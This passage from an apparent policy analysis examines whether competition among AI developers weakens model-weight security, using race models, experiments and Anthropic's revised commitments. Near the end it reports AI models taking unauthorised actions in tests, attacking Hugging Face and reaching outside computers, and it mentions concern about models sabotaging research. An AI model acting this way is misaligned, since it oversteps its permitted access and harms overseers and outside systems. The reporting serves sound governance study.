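The outcome reverses if the slowdown from strong security is small enough. Switching to strong security lowers a company's own expected loss by 10, whatever its rival does. If the switch also lowers its chance of winning by d percentage points, that reduces its payoff by d, because each point is worth 1. Strong security is therefore the better choice against either kind of rival whenever d is below 10. With d = 8, for example, it gives a payoff of 45 instead of 43 against a careful rival and 27 instead of 25 against a careless one. Measures that slow a company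 very little, such as a cap on outgoing data, can end this kind of race without any agreement between the companies. A large enough penalty for weak security would also end it.

The threshold falls as the prize grows. If the prize were worth 200 and the losses from theft stayed the same, a company would gain from strong security only if it reduced the company's chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. So companies that expect enormous profits from being first may reject even security measures that would slow them down only slightly.

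Making theft more harmful does not necessarily lead companies to choose stronger security. If every outcome in the table included an extra loss of 1,000, both companies would be far worse off, but ordinary security would still be the better reply, because the only losses that affect a company's choice are the 10 points it can prevent by that choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both, whoever caused it, so the size of the disaster cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Under some conditions, both players rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls this set of conditions the "suicide region"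 and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

This cancellation is only partial for security, because a company that protects its own weights prevents some thefts. But if a thief could use the rival's model just as well, the company prevents little of the harm, and its situation is closer to the one Tan describes.

### More rivals and bigger prizes

More detailed models of AI races mostly concern safety or research speed rather than protection against theft, but the basic conflict is similar.

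*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win somewhere in between, with a lower value the more hostile the teams are.

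Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each team values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would prefer to, because nearly a 50 percent chance of getting 1 is better than an 80 percent chance of getting 0.5. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between the teams (0.5 here), up to a maximum of 1.

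Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams and increasing hostility between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rose when teams knew more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns its lead is small has reason to fear that too much caution will lose it the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

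When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the same critical number and more dangerous when it is above. With few rivals, a firm can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore don't recommend always restricting computing power. They find that mergers, credible promises to be careful, and a cautious public AI project can also help sometimes.

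Some of this probably applies to security. If there are only a few frontier developers, limiting their resources might lead them to spend less on security, while helping them pay for security might not speed up the race much. The effect of mergers is harder to judge. They would leave fewer companies to steal from, but each would be a more valuable target, which a state might consider worth a top-priority operation. A model of safety alone leaves out this increase in each target's value.

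In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, all three benefit, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it.

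Slowing down reduces the danger in Gan's main scenario, because researchers have more time to learn how to make each model safe. A developer accepts another month of delay if this reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from finishing a month earlier, and π the share of the total value that only the winner gets. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percent. Three developers bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and a smaller part arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates.

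In this scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. The risk from racing rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because he set κ so that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research, the model is not evidence that real developers race this hard. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but the contest explains less of the difference.

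Gan disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about whether one careful company can improve the whole race. According to the Harris School article, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, rivals hardly react when one developer slows slightly. If one developer slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, but this achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that would come from binding all three to the rule. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up. A company that adopts strong security alone therefore can't count on others to follow.

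Gan's value for κ also gives a rough idea of how long a delay would change a company's decision. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. In a race between two companies, one would have to finish about eight months late for its chance of winning to fall to 35 percent, as in the two-company example. Strong security becomes the better choice when it lowers that chance by less than 10 points, which corresponds to a delay of a little over five months. A team working at two thirds of its rival's speed would fall further behind than that in any race that took the rival more than about 11 months. By this estimate, strict rules for researchers could easily slow a company too much for it to adopt them alone, while a measure that delays it by a few weeks would not.

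### When rivals hold back

In the two-company example, each company chooses once and can't respond to its rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can see what the other does and change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, a company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

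The firms can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety does. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk from racing as a single constant rate and compare it with two thresholds:

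- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
- Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the risk is 0.9 and both firms would prefer to pace. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it keeps racing for a gain of 1.5 percent.

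If safety advances at 90 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, the firms give up less growth by holding back. The thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to sustain pacing. Security should work similarly, since restraint is easier to sustain if researchers can work at nearly full speed under strict rules.

Tan finds that a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone, because a player who waits just lets the other deploy and faces the same disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worse disaster can deter players, because a leader who slows down makes everyone safer for as long as the rival is behind, and the rival may then hold back too.

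The low-risk case is probably more realistic for weight theft. The firms hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

In some races, each firm is willing to stop if the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which can stop developing but can't start again. If each can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the danger gets too high. If the news is delayed, each would rather confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If the delay is very long, both may race until disaster strikes.

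Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or never stop. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

A small change to the two-company example produces a similar problem. Suppose strong security lowers a company's chance of winning by 10 points instead of 15, and thieves mostly switch to whichever company is easier to rob. The expected loss to each company is 5 if both have strong security, 20 if only one does and 25 if neither does. If its rival has strong security, a company gets 45 with strong security and 40 with ordinary security. If its rival has ordinary security, it gets 20 with strong security and 25 with ordinary security. Each company therefore wants to match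 the other's security, as the airlines did in Kunreuther and Heal's example.

It is therefore important for companies to know what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider internal models that a firm hides until it releases them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With their profit figures from the example above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. A firm that breaks away gets 0.34 if its rival notices immediately but 0.42 if its rival never notices, so secrecy can make breaking away more profitable than pacing.

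This is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information increases the danger. In their model, teams learn how capable everyone is and then choose once, so they can't punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond. A company may be more likely to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but more likely to show restraint if it can check that the rival is keeping to its rules.

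Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Companies could delay security work for the same reason. The first to build a weight enclave will make expensive mistakes that later ones can avoid, so each has some reason to let another go first.

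### Experiments with people and language models

Two experiments in 2026 used nearly the same game to study how players behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points per round, 2.4 or 2.0 compared with 1.0 or 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one.

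The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all his earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of his choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by his group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser kept his small earnings from the rounds and faced no such risk.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average 61, 27 or 7 points each, depending on the maximum risk. Both choosing Safe was therefore much better for both players at the two higher risk levels, yet people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

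Players had a good reason to choose Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it. This raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points.

The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were about equally likely to choose Unsafe whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The better-known findings come from later, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the fullest statistical model, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 when the race was level. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

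The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but it could also be sound strategy, because a player half a step behind would get none of the prize and one Unsafe choice could restore the tie.

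Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors, so this was not an independent replication. The seven model versions tested did not share a common strategy. Even models with similar rates of Unsafe choices reacted differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. The effect of being behind depended on the model and on the personality it was told to adopt. Adding players did not steadily increase or decrease Unsafe choices.

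Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. A model could often recite the rules but still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Some models changed their choices when the researchers did the arithmetic for them or relabeled the answers, although the game was the same. These results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would behave if it helped run a real company.

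The experiment with people is more informative, but it still differs greatly from a real decision about security. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, whereas a theft can hurt everyone. The participants also had no staff, investors or laws to consider. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people copied their opponent's carelessness, which fits the theory and did not depend on who was ahead.

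### Where security differs from safety

Applying these models to security is reasonable as far as costs are concerned. Safety work competes with performance for resources, which *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls a "safety-performance tradeoff", and security competes for the same money and staff time. In Gan's model and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies choose only how fast to go, not how much to spend on safety. Those two models can therefore describe anything that slows research, including a ban on interactive coding.

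Unlike more careful model testing, security may help a company keep its lead over rivals by keeping its algorithmic insights secret. Racing can therefore prompt companies to spend more on security.

Suppose the loser in the two-company example can copy 30 points' worth of the prize if the winner has ordinary security, but nothing if the winner has strong security. Strong security still lowers a company's chance of winning to 35 percent if its rival has only ordinary security.

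| | Rival has strong security | Rival has ordinary security |
|---|---|---|
| Company has strong security | 45 | 39.5 |
| Company has ordinary security | 30.5 | 25 |

Strong security is now the better choice in both cases. The company wins less often because security slows it as much as before, but it keeps the whole prize when it wins.

Competition gives developers a reason to guard against thieves who would use what they steal to compete, but not against criminals who want the model for attacks. It may therefore encourage secrecy about research while discouraging protection that mainly benefits outsiders. A few measures, such as vetting staff, do some work toward both keeping research secret and protecting outsiders.

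Successful security can also make the race more intense. If both companies in the example have ordinary security, the winner ends up with 70 and the loser with 30, so winning is worth 40 more than losing. If both have strong security, winning is worth 100 more. Each extra percentage point in the chance of winning, and anything that saves time, is then worth two and a half times as much.

Successfully protecting its secrets may give a company more reason to neglect the rest of its security, or the safety of its models, because it raises the value of winning relative to losing. For example, a measure against sabotage might lower the company's chance of winning by 15 percentage points but also lower its expected losses from sabotage by 10 units. If winning is worth 40 units more than losing, the lower chance of winning reduces the company's expected payoff by 6 units, so the measure is worthwhile.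 If winning is worth 100 units more, the reduction is 15 units, which is more than the measure saves.

In Gan's model, a larger prize for the winner has a similar effect. When the winner alone gets 25 percent of the total value, racing developers spend 8 percent of their computing power on research, and the risk of catastrophe is 49 percent. When the winner alone gets 50 percent, developers spend 50 percent of their computing power on research, and the risk rises to 75 percent.

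Gan also considers the opposite of perfect secrecy, in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. His argument covers only research findings, so it is not a reason to leave model weights unprotected.

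Security adds more to the value of winning an AGI race if the winner's lead would be short without it. RAND describes two views of how long a lead would last. In one, rivals imitate the leader and invest until they catch up, as they did with earlier technologies. Security could then matter a great deal to the race, because it prevents imitation. In the other, AGI might let the leader stay ahead permanently. Winning would then be hugely valuable even without security, so security would add less.

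Security may also make it harder for rivals to trust each other. Isolated networks, sealed compartments and limits on what staff may say hide a company's progress from rivals as well as from spies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that delays in noticing a rival's progress make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal research could shorten the delay. But each evaluator is another person a spy could bribe.

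A lead that is secure from theft can let a developer be more cautious. In an example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6. If a theft halved that lead, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 percent. But the leader might instead use a secure lead to earn more money, in which case security would not improve safety.

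Most of these effects depend on who the thief is, and none of the race models includes a thief. In these models, danger comes from the companies' own work and grows with their speed or carelessness. The models therefore can't show how much security a race would produce, such as whether companies would end up at SL2 or SL4.

They do support the narrower prediction that competition should most weaken measures that slow research a lot and mainly protect other people, such as the SL5 rules on how researchers may use the weights. It should have less effect on measures that take little time or money, and may even encourage those that keep secrets from rivals.

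## What developers have promised and done under competitive pressure

Anthropic has loosened its written security promises twice since early 2025, and the second time it gave competition as a reason. Its actual protections seem to have improved slowly over the same period. Other developers have published less about their decisions, so most of the evidence on how competition affects security comes from Anthropic.

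A race to the bottom can happen without anyone's security getting worse, as in the two-company example, where both companies keep ordinary security. The sign of a race is therefore a developer that considers a protection necessary but holds back because of what its rivals do or might do. A developer might also hold back without any rivals, because a measure is too difficult or because it has changed its mind about the danger.

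### Escape clauses

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe AI risks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published such a policy by August 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Several of these policies left developers free to weaken their protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerously capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release, announce the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind recommended security levels for different capabilities in its February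 2025 framework, but warned that one developer's security would be worth much less to society if the rest of the field didn't match it.

In its framework of the same month, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Although that exception doesn't mention rivals, a company losing ground to them could easily decide that a slow and expensive measure was impracticable. In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state, which is roughly the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop.

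In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises a moderate level of protection whatever its rivals do, and more if it has strong evidence that they are careful too. In that case, it would delay its development until it had reduced risk at least as much as they had. It would also delay if it had a clear lead in building AI that can automate research, but only for as long as it believed the lead was significant.

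OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when companies can't confirm how secure their rivals are, which is usually the case because security is mostly hidden. OpenAI's clause requires a company to keep its strong safeguards until it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's lets a company keep weaker ones until it can confirm that its rivals are careful. If companies could see each other's security, the two clauses might produce similar results. The difference is smaller in practice because OpenAI's policy is vague about which security measures it requires.

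Anthropic's policy makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are just as risky, it must publish what it knows about how its protections compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the decision. Ordinarily, the chief executive and one other official decide.

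### The insider exception of May 2025

Anthropic's policy used to match each level of dangerous capability with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. This version took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, to its new model Claude Opus 4.

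A footnote in the new version narrowed what the standard required against employees. It called for robust controls only against "basic" insiders, meaning people who neither had lasting access to the systems that process model weights nor could request temporary access. All other insiders counted as "sophisticated" and fell outside the standard. The distinction depended mainly on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker who couldn't request access counted as basic. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

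Because of the exception, Anthropic's standard did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with real access, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic explains the change in the policy's changelog. The standard was meant to stop a model from helping many people make weapons, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal a model didn't add much to the risk. Models that can do a junior researcher's job also required ASL-3 security, and for those Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself would sabotage the company's work.

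The point about weapons is weaker than it looks. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a permanent copy without safeguards, while a company can usually fix a jailbreak. Few employees would do this, but the standard covered terrorist groups even though few of them can break into an AI company.

The timing also invites suspicion. If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, its own policy would have required interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't implement those, it would have had to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training any equally capable model until it met the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected at the time that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision".

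Anthropic didn't mention competitors, and nothing it has published shows whether it could have met the older standard in time. The change looks more like an attempt to avoid an expensive failure than a response to any particular rival. Competition may still have mattered, because a delay to a flagship model costs more when customers can go elsewhere.

Anthropic has taken the threat from insiders more seriously in later documents. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers guard against threats from inside the company as well as outside. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's 2026 prospectus warned investors that people might get jobs there under false identities, or that others might pressure its employees into handing over secrets. These statements are consistent with Anthropic's 2025 argument, which was only that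 insiders didn't matter much for the models of that time. But in August 2026, when its models were far more capable, the company conceded that it still couldn't reliably stop sophisticated insiders.

### From requirement to recommendation

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the security parts of the May 2025 and July 2026 versions.

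| What the model can do | Required in 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in 2026 | Its recommendation to the industry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass harm | ASL-3, against thieves who don't work for a state | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams develop new weapons of this kind | Probably ASL-4, with details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
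| Speed up AI research dramatically | At least ASL-4, against state-level thieves | Ambitious security research, plus monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic reworded the capabilities between the two versions, so the rows match only approximately. The main change is still visible in the last row, where protection against states went from a requirement to a recommendation.

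Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from a common effort but nobody gains by acting alone. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

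The clearest sign so far of a race to the bottom on security is that Anthropic loosened its security promise in case a careless rival overtook it, though none had. The company says that keeping the risk reliably low would probably take something like SL4, and that it can't promise this alone because of what others might do.

The argument applies better to pauses than to security. If Anthropic stops training, its rivals can carry on and the world may be no safer, but protecting its weights removes a target for thieves whatever those rivals do. For security, the argument holds only if SL4 would slow Anthropic so much that it fell behind, or if thieves could easily steal an equally good model from another developer. Either could be true, but the policy doesn't estimate how likely either is.

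Critics see the rewrite as a retreat. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed it among the Anthropic decisions he thinks are hard to reconcile with the company's mission, and described it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of choices that had lost the company money or time, including strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay to the Mythos model. These were real sacrifices, but none of them mainly protects Anthropic's weights from theft, so they don't address the complaint about SL4.

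Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises a different Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival does the same, arguing that Anthropic will never have to keep it because at least one rival will refuse. The commitments in the 2026 policy are less open to this objection because they concern only competitors that have built, or will soon build, a model capable of automating AI research, and there may be just two or three of those. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every one of them, so a single secretive company could keep the commitments from ever applying.

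The new policy was soon tested. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and did not think that Mythos 5.2, its newest release at the time, had reached the threshold.

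Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required protection against state-level thieves for a model that could dramatically accelerate research. Ratings reported that December put Anthropic short of that standard, at SL3 or just below. The requirement may not have applied yet, because it depended on what an actual model could do. But if the next model has that capability, Anthropic would probably have had to stop under the old policy, whereas it can continue under the new one. Whether continuing is sensible or reckless depends largely on whether its rivals would have stopped too.

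### Protections that didn't wait for rivals

The companies have also adopted measures that their competitors had not agreed to match. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and only after a colleague approved the request. Research tools would work without direct access to the weights. The company would plant fake weights as traps for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said many measures were already in place.

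Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a substantial expense, but most of the standard's controls add only small delays to a researcher's day, and many also protect trade secrets. A company therefore has reason to adopt such controls even if its rivals don't.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One was to start "moonshot" research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company had done so by April and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is much easier than securing a data centre, so this counts for little until the research produces something. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was also almost three months early in reaching a goal on testing its safeguards, but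 that goal concerned people who trick a model into giving dangerous answers, not people who steal it.

The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it is failing to reach it. It also keeps old versions online so that readers can check. This makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly than it was in 2025, when one footnote was enough to do so.

### The pauses of 2026

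The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. That followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

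The companies took these pauses because their models had accessed systems they should not have, and nobody had stolen a model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes four of its models that got into outside computers after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. Better isolation would also make models harder to steal, but even a company that contained its models perfectly could still have a spy on its staff.

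The pauses do show that a frontier developer can accept a delay of several weeks without first getting its rivals to agree. The delay may have been easier to accept because the two companies stopped at around the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other, although nothing suggests that they coordinated. The incidents had also harmed or alarmed people outside the companies, who could put pressure on them by complaining publicly, which would not happen after an undetected theft.

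A later delay is better evidence about security, because Anthropic made it partly to prevent theft. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company disclosed that it had put off a new model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month to protect its weights better. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei described what appears to be the same delay. Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

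Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It is replacing other companies' software with its own. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to security, alignment and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

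Six weeks matters in an industry where, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose half its lead. But by Gan's rough estimate of the value of a head start, a company that starts six weeks behind an equal rival would see its chance of winning fall only from 50 to about 47 percent. That is well within the 10 points that a company in the two-company example would give up for strong security. A delay of this size is therefore about what the theory predicts for a selfish company, and it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the much longer slowdown that SL5 might bring.

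The real loss may be even smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects during the delay. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models while it waits for better systems to detect and prevent misuse. This pause has more to do with misuse by customers than with theft.

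Anthropic was evidently short of time, not money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and thezvi concludes that it won't slow down substantially unless the whole industry does. Its willingness to lose six weeks on its own is compatible with that conclusion.

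Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company kept releasing products on schedule. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the essay came out, but the essay may not have been the cause, because an index provider was adding the stock the same day. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which also makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay.

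### A race to the top?

Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive standards down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that a race to the bottom could make the risks of AI more acute. But he thinks companies can also compete to be the most responsible, which he calls a "race to the top".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

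He gives no figures, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that candidates may also flatter their new employer. Still, the mechanism is plausible for practices that people can see and like. It fits strong security poorly, because outsiders can barely see it and many researchers would rather avoid its restrictions. Competition for staff probably discourages the most burdensome measures.

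Companies can also copy each other's security measures. If Anthropic publishes a design for its restricted computers and shows that research continues at a tolerable speed, rivals can no longer claim that such restrictions are unworkable. Anthropic's own policy says that if a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, although it won't necessarily delay a model.

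### What the public knows about breaches

Nobody has publicly shown that a thief took the weights of a leading model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models.

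Other cases involved research secrets. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

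In three of these four cases, the person responsible apparently had legitimate access to what leaked. The same is true of the contractors whose access led to the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. These cases are too few to show how often insiders are responsible, and companies may find it easier to identify a leaker than a foreign hacker. But they are a reason to doubt the decision to leave trusted insiders out of a security standard.

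These cases are weak evidence about the effects of competition, since a company might suffer a breach because it was racing, because it was careless, or because a highly skilled spy targeted it. The number of known breaches doesn't show whether security is improving either, because a company that gets better at detecting intruders will find more of them. Breaches can also take a long time to become public, as when reporters revealed the break-in at OpenAI more than a year after it happened.

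### Why the record is so thin

Outsiders can follow the companies' promises almost word by word, but they see very little of the protections. They can tell that Anthropic's commitments became weaker, but the evidence that its security improved comes from a few expert judgements and the company's own reports. No outside ratings like those reported in December 2026 are public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so nobody can say whether they are ahead of or behind the other two companies.

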